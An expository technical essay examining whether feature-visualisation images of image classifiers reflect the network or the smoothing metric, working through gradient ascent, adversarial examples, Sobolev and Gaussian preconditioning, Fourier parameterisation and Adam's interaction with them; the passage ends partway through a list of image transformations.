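# Smoothed Gradients in Feature Visualisation: Do the Images Show the Model or the Metric?

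## Background: images made by optimisation, and why they come out as noise

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that makes one chosen part of an image classifier respond as strongly as possible. Researchers make these images to find out what a network has learned to detect, because they can learn almost nothing by reading its parameters directly. AlexNet, the network used in much of the early work, has 60 million of them. The technique dates from 2009 and is still in use. In its most direct form, it produces images that look like television static. Readable images come from procedures that reduce this noise, many of which smooth the image or the signal used to update it. Researchers disagree about how much of the resulting image comes from the network and how much from the smoothing.

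### Units, scores and gradients

A convolutional classifier is a neural network that labels images by applying layers of small learned filters. The image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Each first-layer filter slides over the grid and outputs a high value wherever the patch beneath it matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge at some angle or a blob of colour. One filter's outputs form a new grid, called a channel, and the channels of one layer are the input to the next. These networks became the dominant method for image recognition after 2012, when one of them reached an error rate of 16.4% on the ImageNet benchmark, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013).

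A unit, the part of the network under study, may be a single neuron, a whole channel, or the score for a class. Researchers look inside networks to discover features that the networks learned without being given labels for them. For example, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) reports a channel in the fifth layer of a close copy of AlexNet that responds to human and animal faces, although none of the labels in the training data is "face".

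The network computes one score per class, and the softmax then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. People who visualise a class usually optimise the image for the score rather than the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explained that the probability of "gorilla" also rises when the scores of all the other classes fall, so an image that raises it need not have much to do with gorillas. They tried both targets and got poor images from the probability. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got poor images from the probability but were less sure why, since the softmax may simply be hard to optimise through.

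A unit responds to an image $x$ with a value $a(x)$. The gradient of $a$ with respect to the input, $\partial a/\partial x$, has one entry for every number in the image, and each entry gives the rate at which the response would rise if that number increased slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient. Visualisation uses it to change the image while the weights stay fixed, whereas training uses the same calculation to change the weights instead.

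The gradient has the same shape as the image, so one can display it as a picture and measure its spatial frequencies, which describe how rapidly brightness varies across it. A clear sky has almost only low frequencies, while edges, fine texture and pixel-by-pixel flicker have high ones. Photographs have much more energy at low frequencies than at high ones, a balance that the gradient of a trained classifier generally lacks.

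### Activation maximisation

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximisation and gave it its name. They looked for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} a(x),$$

the image with the highest response among all images of a fixed overall size $\rho$. Without the limit on size, one could often raise the response just by turning up the contrast. For a unit in the first layer, whose response is a weighted sum of the pixels, the answer is the filter itself. For deeper units no such formula exists, so they searched by gradient ascent. They filled the image with random values between 0 and 1, computed the gradient, and moved the image a small step along it:

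$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ sets the length of the step. They then rescaled the image to the average size of a training example and repeated the cycle until the response hardly increased any more.

Erhan and colleagues got better results than they had expected. From nine random starting points, most runs for a given unit ended at roughly the same pattern, and some of the patterns for networks trained on handwritten digits looked like rough digits. But the images were small (28 by 28 pixels for digits, 12 by 12 for patches of natural images), and the networks were early designs that had learned without labels, not convolutional classifiers. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer ended at the same pattern. They still thought the method would probably give good pictures for convolutional networks with large inputs.

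Simonyan and colleagues tried it on one in 2013. Their network had learned 1,000 ImageNet classes from 1.2 million photographs, and they replaced the fixed size with a penalty:

$$\arg\max_I\; S_c(I) - \lambda\|I\|_2^2.$$

Here $S_c(I)$ is the score of class $c$ for the image $I$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large pixel values. The optimisation began from an image of zeros instead of noise, and the average training image was added to the result. The pictures contained recognisable pieces of the classes, such as dog faces and fox ears, often several in one frame, so the 2009 prediction had come partly true. The penalty discourages extreme values, but it is the same for a smooth patch as for a rapidly varying one of equal strength, so it does little to remove the fine-grained pattern.

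### What plain gradient ascent produces

Yosinski and colleagues sorted the contents of unconstrained images into extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns, and copies of common motifs with no overall arrangement. Olah and colleagues say that carefully tuning the step length does not help. If the optimisation runs long enough, the image tends to show some of what the neuron detects in ordinary images, but the high-frequency patterns still dominate.

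"Noise" is a slightly misleading word for these images. The search may begin from random values, but the image it produces is not random, since the unit responds to it very strongly. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran gradient ascent on the class probabilities of AlexNet until the network assigned the target class 99.99% confidence. Most of the images were unrecognisable. When they added a penalty of the kind Simonyan and colleagues had used, the images became easier to recognise and the confidence fell slightly.

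Images made by optimising pixels directly still come out noisy after ten years of larger and better networks. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) reports high-frequency artefacts, *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares them to the patterns in adversarial examples, and *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) also mentions the missing global structure. Two recent applications of the method still need countermeasures against high-frequency noise. *SALVE* (2025) applies the method to the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a dictionary of patterns, only a few of which are active at once, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies it inside image generators. Even with countermeasures, the results can disappoint. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports artefacts and repetitive patterns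 in the output of the traditional methods.

High frequencies dominate these images, but the reason is less clear. Yosinski and colleagues offered a hypothesis based on the first layer. In networks like theirs, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average response of 90 to ordinary photographs, while the five with the highest frequencies averaged 5.4. To use both, a unit in the next layer may need much larger weights on the weaker high-frequency channels. The gradient passes back through the same weights, which would amplify its high-frequency part. They called this one tentative explanation and asked for more study. Olah and colleagues pointed instead to layers that skip positions as they shrink the grid, which creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but said they did not fully understand the patterns either.

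### The kinship with adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small, often invisible change chosen to make a network give the wrong answer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described such examples and found them by optimising the input, much as activation maximisation does. Given a photograph $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they searched for the smallest change $r$ such that the network assigns $l$ to $x + r$. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich", though the photographs looked unchanged.

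The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) reduced the accuracy of small classifiers to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but 51% of them were still classified correctly. Many of the adversarial images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data, so they cannot all be accidents of one training run.

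Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linear behaviour with many inputs is enough to explain this. Suppose a unit adds up its inputs with weights $w$. If each of $n$ inputs may move by at most $\epsilon$, the response rises most when every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The rise is then $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight, so it grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than $\epsilon$. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, the size Yosinski and colleagues used, contains 154,587 numbers. If all the weights had the same magnitude, shifting each number by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, would raise the response as much as moving about 600 of them across their whole range. Deep networks are not linear,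 but Goodfellow and colleagues held that they are close enough to linear for the argument to apply, and their one-step attack based on it fooled a wide variety of models.

One of their cases bears directly on feature visualisation. They trained logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, and 99% of digits after each pixel was shifted by 0.25 in the worst direction. For this model, the worst direction is known exactly and is given by the signs of the weights. Displayed as an image, it has no obvious connection with 3s or 7s. An image can therefore show exactly what moves a model's output and still mean nothing to a human viewer, so illegibility alone doesn't prove that a visualisation has failed.

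An adversarial example starts from a photograph and stays close to it, whereas a feature visualisation made by plain activation maximisation starts from noise or a blank image and ends up far from any photograph. Nguyen and colleagues stressed this distance and explained it by arguing that a classifier learns only to separate classes, and so assigns each class a region of image space that may be vastly larger than the part real examples occupy. Nothing in the training keeps a search for the highest score inside the occupied part. Research on both phenomena continues, including *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) on adversarial examples.

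### A picture of a unit and a map of an image

The paper by Simonyan and colleagues also describes the saliency map, a heatmap over a photograph that marks the pixels said to matter for the network's output. They computed the gradient of the class score at that photograph and kept, for each pixel, the largest absolute value among the three colours. This takes one backward pass and no optimisation. The reasoning is that near the photograph the score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient as the weights, so a small change to a pixel with a large weight has a large effect on the score.

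A saliency map is used to explain a single decision, for example by showing which pixels of a dog photograph the score for "dog" depends on. A feature visualisation starts without a photograph and is meant to show what a unit responds to in general. This broader claim is harder to check because there is no photographed object to compare the image with. Both methods rely on the same gradient, so evidence that it misleads in one setting is relevant to the other.

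### What it would take for the picture to be faithful

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does on a stated set of inputs. Two tests determine how faithful a feature visualisation is.

The image should change when the model's behaviour changes, not merely when the method changes. Two checks can test this: altering the network while keeping the procedure fixed, and altering the procedure while keeping the network fixed. Yosinski and colleagues unintentionally did the second. They tried 300 random settings of their constraints and picked four that gave recognisable but different pictures. For the same "gorilla" unit in the same network, one setting brings out low-frequency shapes, another high-frequency patterns, and another a sparse set of important regions. They recommended viewing all four pictures together, which is sensible if each shows a real part of what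 the unit responds to. But they chose the settings by eye, which favours pictures that look like gorillas to a human.

The image should also help a reader predict the unit's responses. The same paper has a more encouraging example of this. One channel seemed to detect dog faces, judging by the nine training images that activated it most. Its optimised images also showed hints of flowers, and when a flowered blanket appeared in front of the webcam, the channel responded to the flowers. A reader with only the nine photographs would have missed that. This is a single channel, picked to illustrate the paper's software, so it shows only that such predictions can succeed.

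Prediction needs a stated set of inputs, and most of the dispute about smoothing is about which set to use. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, chose natural images. They wrote that classifiers are "essentially 'unspecified'" outside the images they were trained on, and that there is comparatively little interest in what classifiers do elsewhere because people apply them to natural images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, who published a severe critique of feature visualisation in 2024, also took its aim to be explaining how networks process natural input. On that view, the noise is a distraction, and removing it loses nothing of value as long as the remaining image predicts responses to photographs.

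Someone worried about attacks has to consider all possible images. Szegedy and colleagues could change the prediction for every photograph they tried, and Nguyen and colleagues imagined an intruder fooling a face-recognition camera with a pattern that no bystander would take for a face. For studying attacks, the noise is among the most useful things a visualisation can show, and a smoothed picture leaves it out. A smoothed picture can therefore pass the prediction test on photographs but fail it on images in general.

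Neither choice of inputs is enough to make a readable picture trustworthy. Dog ears in a smoothed image might appear because the unit detects dog ears and smoothing removed the noise that hid them. They might also appear because smoothing favours large, soft, photograph-like shapes, which the viewer then interprets as dog ears.

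## How the choice of metric changes the gradient

Smoothing the gradient is equivalent to changing the metric, the rule that measures the size of a change to the image. Sometimes a new metric only changes how quickly the search reaches a given image, but in other cases, several of them common in feature visualisation, it changes which image the search reaches.

### A steepest direction requires a metric

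Write $g$ for the pixel gradient, the list of partial derivatives that the backward pass, or backpropagation, computes. A small change $d$ to the image then changes the response by about

$$g \cdot d = \sum_i g_i d_i.$$

This formula gives the rise for any change, but it does not determine a best one, since doubling $d$ doubles the rise. "Steepest" means the greatest rise for a change of a given size, so it depends on how size is measured. *Repulsive Curves* (2020), a paper on optimising the shapes of curves, likewise distinguishes the differential, which describes the effect of every small perturbation, from the gradient, which exists only relative to an inner product. An inner product is a rule that assigns lengths and angles to changes.

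Plain gradient ascent contains a hidden choice of this kind, because it adds a multiple of $g$ to the image and so treats a list of rates as if it were an image. Suppose a programmer stores red values on a scale from 0 to 255, and green and blue values on a scale from 0 to 1. The derivatives for red are then 1/255 of what they would be on a scale from 0 to 1, and each unit of change covers 1/255 as much of the range. The same update rule therefore changes the red in the picture only 1/65,025 as much, although the network computes what it did before.

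The most useful metrics take the form of a symmetric matrix $M$ that gives a change $d$ the squared size $d^\top M d$. The matrix must be positive definite, meaning that this number is positive for every change except zero. To find the steepest direction, maximise $g \cdot d$ among all changes with $d^\top M d = \epsilon^2$. At the maximum, the gradient of the objective is proportional to the gradient of the constraint, so $g = 2\mu M d$ for some positive number $\mu$, and therefore

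$$d \propto M^{-1} g, \qquad \text{which gives the step} \qquad x \leftarrow x + \eta\, M^{-1} g.$$

If $M$ is the identity matrix $I$, this is plain gradient ascent. For any other fixed $M$, the matrix $M^{-1}$ is a preconditioner, a linear operation applied to the gradient before each step.

A short enough step of this kind raises the response wherever $g$ is not zero. To first order, the rise is $\eta\, g^\top M^{-1} g$, which is positive because the inverse of a positive definite matrix is also positive definite. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2024) give the same argument for descent in *Spatiotemporal Bilateral Gradient Filtering for Inverse Rendering*. (Inverse rendering means recovering shapes, textures or materials from pictures, and much of the recent work on smoothed gradients comes from this field.) The raw pixel gradient is therefore only one of many uphill directions. Each positive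 definite metric gives one, and the network's weights don't determine which metric to use.

### L2, L∞ and Sobolev metrics

The L2 metric squares the change at each pixel, adds the squares and takes the square root. Plain gradient ascent uses this metric. It ignores where the pixels are, so brightening every pixel by 0.01 has the same size as brightening and darkening alternate pixels by 0.01.

Under L∞, the size of a change is the largest change to any single number in the image. No matrix $M$ can express this rule, but its steepest step is $\epsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) compares sign gradient descent with ordinary gradient descent, treating both as steepest descent under different norms.

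Taking the sign of each derivative can greatly change the balance of frequencies in a gradient. In a two-pixel image with derivatives 5 and −3, the gradient is the sum of a uniform part, 1 at both pixels, and an alternating part, 4 at the first pixel and −4 at the second. The signs are +1 and −1, so taking them removes the uniform part and leaves a purely alternating pattern. Olah and colleagues observed the same tendency in *Feature Visualization*, where the steepest direction under L∞ had more high-frequency content than the L2 gradient.

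A Sobolev metric also takes account of differences between neighbouring pixels. Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced it to feature visualisation, after researchers had already used it for other image problems. They pointed out that the L2 inner product contains no notion of smoothness, so the gradients computed with it contain none either. Their replacement is

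$$\langle v, w\rangle_{H^1} = \int v\,w \;+\; \gamma \int \nabla v \cdot \nabla w,$$

where $\nabla v$ is the slope of $v$ across the image and $\gamma$ sets how much slopes count. Under this rule, the alternating change from the L2 example is much larger than the uniform one, because it is steep everywhere.

The Sobolev gradient $h$ is the image whose new inner product with any change $v$ equals the first-order rise in the response:

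$$\int h\,v + \gamma\int \nabla h\cdot\nabla v = \int g\,v \quad \text{for every } v.$$

Integration by parts turns $\int \nabla h \cdot \nabla v$ into $-\int (\Delta h)\, v$, provided that nothing is left over at the image border, as when the image wraps round or has zero slope there. Here $\Delta$ is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives across and down the image. The equation holds for every $v$ only if $h - \gamma \Delta h = g$, so

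$$h = (I - \gamma\Delta)^{-1} g.$$

In the notation used earlier, $M = I - \gamma\Delta$.

The effect is easiest to see on a single wave. If $g = \cos(kx)$, then $\Delta g = -k^2 g$, and the solution is

$$h = \frac{\cos(kx)}{1+\gamma k^2}.$$

The Sobolev gradient contains the same waves as the pixel gradient, in the same positions, each divided by $1 + \gamma k^2$. Uniform brightness ($k = 0$) is unchanged, a wave at $k = 1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ loses half its strength, and for large $k$ the divisor grows roughly with the square of the frequency. *Extreme flows* (2026), which concerns fluid dynamics, therefore describes the Sobolev gradient as a low-pass filter applied to the L2 gradient. The weight $\gamma$ controls the amount of smoothing. *Numerical methods for diffusion coefficient recovery* (2026) notes for its own version of the formula that a large weight smooths strongly and a very small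 one has a negligible effect.

### Rescaled coordinates give the same step

Many feature visualisation programs never touch the gradient. They describe the image by other numbers and optimise those. Let $z$ be the new numbers and let $x = Az$ turn them into pixels, for some fixed matrix $A$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $A^\top g$. A plain step changes $z$ by $\eta A^\top g$, and the image therefore changes by

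$$\Delta x = A\,\Delta z = \eta\, A A^\top g.$$

This is the preconditioned step with $M^{-1} = AA^\top$. Conversely, every positive definite preconditioner has a square root that can serve as $A$. For plain gradient ascent, rescaling the coordinates and smoothing the gradient are therefore equivalent. *Preconditioned accelerated gradient descent methods for locally Lipschitz smooth objectives* (2020) similarly calls the choice of another inner product "a preconditioned scheme in disguise".

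The product $AA^\top$ applies the rescaling twice. In *Large Steps in Inverse Rendering of Geometry*, Nicolet, Jacobson and Jakob (2021) optimised three-dimensional meshes through coordinates $u$ with $x = (I + \lambda L)^{-1}u$, where $L$ is a Laplacian for the mesh, with the opposite sign to $\Delta$. The resulting step on the vertices is $-\eta(I+\lambda L)^{-2} g$, which applies the smoothing twice. *Computational Design of Free-Form Lampshades* (2026) still uses this form on mesh vertices, with $\lambda = 25$, and notes that stronger smoothing slows convergence towards fine geometric detail.

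In the Fourier parameterisation, which describes an image by its waves, the smoothing comes entirely from the scale attached to each wave. A properly normalised Fourier transform is a rotation of the coordinates, possibly with a reflection, and any such matrix satisfies $AA^\top = I$. By the equivalence, switching from pixels to waves without rescaling them therefore leaves plain gradient ascent unchanged. If one unit of $z$ moves a high-frequency wave a tenth as much as a low-frequency wave, the smoothed step reduces the high-frequency part of the gradient a hundredfold relative to the low-frequency part.

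### Two frequencies, worked through

Consider an image made of only two waves, with amplitude $a$ for the low frequency and $b$ for the high one. Let the response be

$$f(a,b) = a + 4b - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2.$$

The derivatives are $1-a$ and $4-b$, so the response has a single maximum of 8.5 at $(1, 4)$. The unit responds most strongly to an image dominated by the high frequency. Plain gradient ascent from zero with a step size of 1 reaches the maximum in one step.

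Now multiply the low-frequency part of every gradient by 1/2 and the high-frequency part by 1/100. A Sobolev metric produces these factors if the second wave varies about ten times as rapidly as the first. After $n$ steps from zero,

$$a_n = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n, \qquad b_n = 4\left(1 - 0.99^n\right).$$

Ten steps give about (1.00, 0.38). The low-frequency wave has covered almost all of its distance, and the high-frequency wave less than a tenth. A viewer who stopped here would conclude that the unit responds most strongly to a smooth image, although the response is only 1.96 out of a possible 8.5. After 500 steps the search is at about (1.00, 3.97), almost the same point that plain ascent reached at once.

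A larger step size helps only a little, because the same step size applies to both waves. When it reaches 4, the low-frequency wave overshoots and fails to settle, while the high-frequency wave still covers just 4% of its remaining distance per step.

Many methods instead add a penalty on roughness to the objective, which moves the maximum itself. Subtracting $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2 + \tfrac{99}{2}b^2$ from the response moves the maximum to (0.5, 0.04), and more steps don't take a penalised search beyond that point. The smoothed search also passes through (0.5, 0.04), at its first step, but then continues to (1, 4). Baust and colleagues call the penalty explicit regularisation and the change of metric implicit regularisation. Nicolet and colleagues chose a preconditioner because it made their steps smooth without requiring a smooth final shape.

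### Why Adam breaks the equivalence

Few practitioners use plain ascent. *Feature Visualization*, for example, uses Adam to make its images. This optimiser keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square. At each step it divides the first average by the square root of the second for each coordinate separately, so each has its own step length. Without the averaging, the ratio is $g_i/|g_i|$, which is the sign of $g_i$. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) describes Adam with both averaging parameters at zero as steepest descent under L∞.

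"The largest change to any coordinate" depends on the choice of coordinates. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) traces this dependence to Adam's squaring of each gradient entry. Rotating a list of numbers and then squaring each entry gives a different answer from squaring first and then rotating. Adam takes equivalent steps in the new coordinates only when the coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped, whereas plain gradient descent does so under any rotation. Changing from pixels to waves therefore has no effect on plain ascent but can completely alter an Adam run.

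The table shows how much the choice of metric changes the first step from zero in the two-frequency example, where the gradient at zero is (1, 4). The rescaled coordinates are $a = z_1/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = z_2/10$, and squaring their scale factors gives the smoothing factors of 1/2 and 1/100.

| Method | Change in $a$ | Change in $b$ | Ratio $b/a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent | $\eta$ | $4\eta$ | 4 |
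| Plain ascent, smoothed gradient | $0.5\eta$ | $0.04\eta$ | 0.08 |
| Plain ascent, rescaled coordinates | $0.5\eta$ | $0.04\eta$ | 0.08 |
| Adam | $\eta$ | $\eta$ | 1 |
| Adam, smoothed gradient | $\eta$ | $\eta$ | 1 |
| Adam, rescaled coordinates | $0.71\eta$ | $0.1\eta$ | 0.14 |

When Adam receives the smoothed gradient and the coordinates are waves, it cancels the smoothing. Adam divides each coordinate by its own typical size, which removes any fixed factor throughout the run, apart from the effect of a tiny constant it adds to avoid division by zero. If the coordinates are pixels, the cancellation is only partial because blurring mixes neighbouring values. Some of the smoothing also survives when Adam works in the rescaled coordinates, because the conversion back to an image comes after the division. That conversion applies the scaling once instead of twice, so the high frequency moves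 by 0.1 instead of 0.04.

On real meshes, Nicolet and colleagues found that applying Adam to the preconditioned gradient made the result less smooth. Using Adam in the rescaled coordinates did better but left some unevenness. When they replaced Adam's separate step lengths with one shared by all coordinates, the two versions gave results of comparable quality. This is because a shared factor changes the length of a step but not its direction, so working in the rescaled coordinates is again equivalent to multiplying the gradient by $AA^\top$.

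Other researchers accept the mixture of smoothing and Adam. *Integrating Learned Priors through Prior-Space Reparameterization for Physically Based Inverse Rendering* (2026) smooths the gradient, passes it through Adam, and smooths the result again when mapping it back to the material being recovered. The second pass smooths any unevenness Adam introduces. This is a reasonable engineering choice, but no fixed metric $M$ describes the combined step.

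Singh trained copies of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that computed the same function but stored some of their attention weights in rotated coordinates. Plain gradient descent kept the copies indistinguishable. Adam separated them at the first step, and by the end their attention weights, compared in a form that ignores the rotation, were 56% apart. The experiment concerns the training of weights, and the effect may differ in size for images, but it shows that the effect can outlast the early steps. Two images made with the same frequency scaling are therefore comparable only if the optimiser and the coordinates were also the same.

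### When the metric changes the destination

With plain steps and a fixed positive definite $M$, the step $M^{-1}g$ is zero only where $g$ is zero, so the stationary points, where the search can stop, are the same for every such metric. If the search converges and the response has only one stationary point, as in the example above, the metric cannot affect the final image. This guarantee does not hold for a filter that removes all frequencies above a cut-off, because the filter has no inverse. The search then stops as soon as the low-frequency part of the gradient is zero, however large the rest is.

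In real networks, the search can stop in many places. Olah and colleagues described how a preconditioner can stretch and shrink the basins of attraction, the regions from which a search runs to each local optimum. Suppose the response in the two-wave example is instead $-\tfrac{1}{2}(a + 4b - 17)^2$, which reaches its maximum everywhere on the line $a + 4b = 17$. With small steps from zero, plain ascent arrives at (1, 4), while the smoothed search arrives at about (12.9, 1.03). Both searches have fully converged and both images produce the highest possible response, but the first image is mostly high-frequency and the second is mostly low-frequency.

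*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule for linear models with more unknowns than data points. A search with a metric of the form $d^\top M d$ finds the perfect solution closest to its starting point, as measured by that metric. The rule fails for other norms. In one of the paper's examples, the solution depended on the step size, and even with infinitesimally small steps the search did not reach the closest solution. The rule also assumes a linear model, so it does not predict where a search through a deep network will end. It does show that running a search to complete convergence does not necessarily remove the metric's influence.

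Early stopping is a simpler way to get the same effect, as the ten-step result above illustrates. Chang and colleagues use it deliberately, and describe smoothed steps combined with early stopping as a prior in favour of piecewise-smooth solutions. This prior is clearly justified in inverse rendering, where the target is a physical object whose surface is usually smooth in patches, but a unit in a classifier has no such target. It is uncertain whether published feature visualisations look the way they do because of early stopping. Olah and colleagues found that plain descent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests it was merely slow. They also found that the preconditioner seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns when they turned off all other regularisation, and concluded that it was hard to tell whether it only sped up the search or also changed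 the result.

If the response has no finite maximum, the search never converges. Without its squared terms, the example becomes $f = a + 4b$. Plain ascent then increases both amplitudes forever with $b/a = 4$, and smoothed ascent does so with $b/a = 0.08$, so the images grow without limit but never become more alike. Gunasekar and colleagues proved a similar result for linear classifiers trained on separable data with an exponential loss. The weights grow forever, and their final direction is the one with the largest margin in the chosen norm, whatever the starting point and step size, provided the step size is small enough. In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) extended the link between norm and margin to a class of deep networks. Both results concern weights during training, so they are an analogy for images that maximise class scores, which often have no upper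 bound.

Limiting the size of the image makes the answer finite again, but the answer then depends on how size is measured. If $a^2 + b^2$ is fixed, the best image for $a + 4b$ has $b/a = 4$. If the limit applies to $2a^2 + 100b^2$, the size under the smoothed metric, the best image has $b/a = 0.08$. Even a perfect optimiser would return two different images, because the metric is part of the optimisation problem.

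This can happen unintentionally. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to a fixed L2 size after each step. Combined with a smoothed gradient, that rescaling makes the search converge to an image proportional to $M^{-1}g$ instead of $g$. For $a + 4b$ the ratio is again 0.08, even though the stated limit is on ordinary L2 size. Shrinking the image by a fixed percentage after every smoothed step has the same effect. If the objective includes a penalty instead, smoothing does not move the stationary points, because the preconditioner also acts on the penalty's gradient.

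### Gaussian and Sobolev smoothing at the finest frequency

The most familiar way to smooth a gradient is to blur it with a Gaussian, the bell-shaped kernel used in photo-editing software. In one dimension, a Gaussian of width $\sigma$ multiplies a wave of frequency $k$ by $e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}$. Sobolev smoothing multiplies the same wave by $1/(1+\gamma k^2)$, and its kernel has a pointed peak and decays as $e^{-|x|/\sqrt{\gamma}}$. With $\sigma = 2$ and $\gamma = 4$, both kernels have a characteristic length of two pixels. The finest wave a pixel grid can hold repeats every two pixels, so its frequency is $k = \pi$.

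| Wavelength in pixels | Gaussian factor, $\sigma = 2$ | Sobolev factor, $\gamma = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0.000000003 | 0.025 |

The Sobolev and Gaussian filters agree at a wavelength of 8 pixels but differ by a factor of about nine million at the finest wavelength. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, moving the finest wave as far as one plain step would takes about 40 steps with the Sobolev filter and about 370 million with the Gaussian. Forty steps is well within an ordinary run. Baust and colleagues used 160 for one of their networks, and the images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560. The Gaussian's factor is positive, so in exact arithmetic its stationary points are the same as for plain ascent, but no real search would run long enough to show this. An ideal Gaussian blur with this width therefore in practice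 forbids the finest detail, while Sobolev smoothing only delays it.

The filters used in practice are less extreme. Using differences between neighbouring pixels instead of true second derivatives raises the Sobolev factor at the finest frequency from 0.025 to 1/17, or about 0.06. Programs also cut their kernels off at a finite width, and Baust and colleagues used windows of 9 by 9 and 11 by 11 pixels. Truncation affects the Gaussian far more, because its tiny factor depends on near-perfect cancellation between positive and negative contributions. Cutting a one-dimensional Gaussian with $\sigma = 2$ to 11 pixels, and rescaling it to add up to one, changes the factor from $3\times10^{-9}$ to about −0.004. Baust and colleagues matched each kernel's width to its window, which keeps the discarded part small, so their filters should be less affected.

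A truncated Gaussian of this width is not positive definite. At the finest frequency, it multiplies the gradient by a negative factor whose magnitude is over a million times the ideal value, so each step moves slightly downhill at that frequency. Applying the same blur through rescaled coordinates avoids this for plain ascent, because $AA^\top$ squares the factor and makes it positive.

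## The smoothing methods and the images they produce

The methods of 2015 to 2017 mostly change the gradient or the coordinates of the search. Later methods restrict which images the search can return, and one of them, VITAL, can make an image of a class without maximising any response. The images have become easier to recognise, but more of their appearance now comes from photograph statistics that the method supplies.

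### Blurring and rebalancing the gradient

Gradient blurring is the smoothed step described in the previous section, with a Gaussian blur as the filter. Large, soft shapes appear early, and fine detail appears only where the gradient keeps the same direction over many steps. For this reason, *Feature Visualization* questions whether the method is a form of regularisation.

The same article credits gradient blurring to a 2015 blog post by Audun Øygard on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from Google, and image blurring to Nguyen and colleagues. Baust and colleagues instead classify Øygard's method as image blurring and Nguyen's as gradient blurring. The attribution is therefore uncertain, which matters for interpreting the early pictures because the two methods lead to different end points.

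In 2016 Alexander Mordvintsev published a tutorial on DeepDream, a technique that exaggerates the patterns a network detects in an image. The tutorial introduced a different treatment of the gradient, called Laplacian-pyramid normalisation. A Laplacian pyramid splits an image into frequency bands. Subtracting a blurred copy of the image from the original leaves the finest detail, and repeating this on the blurred copy gives the next band, and so on down to the broadest shapes. Mordvintsev's method splits the gradient in the same way, divides each band by its own overall strength, and adds the bands back together.

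In the two-frequency example from the previous section, the gradient at the start is (1, 4). If each wave falls in its own band, normalisation turns this into (1, 1), the same balance that Adam gives when the coordinates are waves. Large structures then grow as fast as fine texture. A Gaussian blur weakens each high frequency by a fixed factor, whereas normalisation depends on the current gradient and would strengthen the high frequencies if they were weak. So no fixed metric describes normalisation, and *Feature Visualization* calls it a kind of adaptive learning rate.

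### Fourier coordinates and decorrelated colours

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert replaced these operations on the gradient with a change of coordinates. Their program stores an image as a list of waves in three colour components. To produce the pixels, it multiplies each wave by a scale factor, applies the inverse Fourier transform, and mixes the colour components into red, green and blue. The gradient passes back through the same steps, and the optimiser adjusts the stored numbers.

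The scale factors and the colour mixture come from photographs. The scale factors give every stored wave equal energy for a typical photograph, so one unit of a low-frequency wave changes the pixel values much more than one unit of a high-frequency wave. *Feature Visualization* measured the correlations between red, green and blue in the training set. If $C$ is the matrix of these correlations, a Cholesky decomposition gives a triangular matrix $L$ with $C = LL^\top$, and $L$ converts independent colour components into correlated ones.

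The previous section showed that a plain step in coordinates $x = Az$ multiplies the pixel gradient by $AA^\top$. Up to a constant, $AA^\top$ is the covariance of photographs, which measures how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together. Under the corresponding metric, a change is smaller the more it resembles the usual variation between photographs. This is a more specific prior than a Gaussian or Sobolev filter, which can be built without photographs.

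The effect on frequency is still similar to Sobolev smoothing. In photographs, the strength of a wave with frequency $k$ is roughly proportional to $1/k$, so a plain step scales high frequencies by about $1/k^2$. Adam applies the scaling only once, so it scales them by about $1/k$. The effect on colour can also be large. If every pair of colours had a correlation of 0.9, a plain step would favour changes in overall brightness 28 times as strongly as changes that separate the colours.

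Most images in the article took 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step, the program altered the image before passing it to the network:

1. It padded the image by 16 pixels.
2. It shifted the image by up to 16 pixels.
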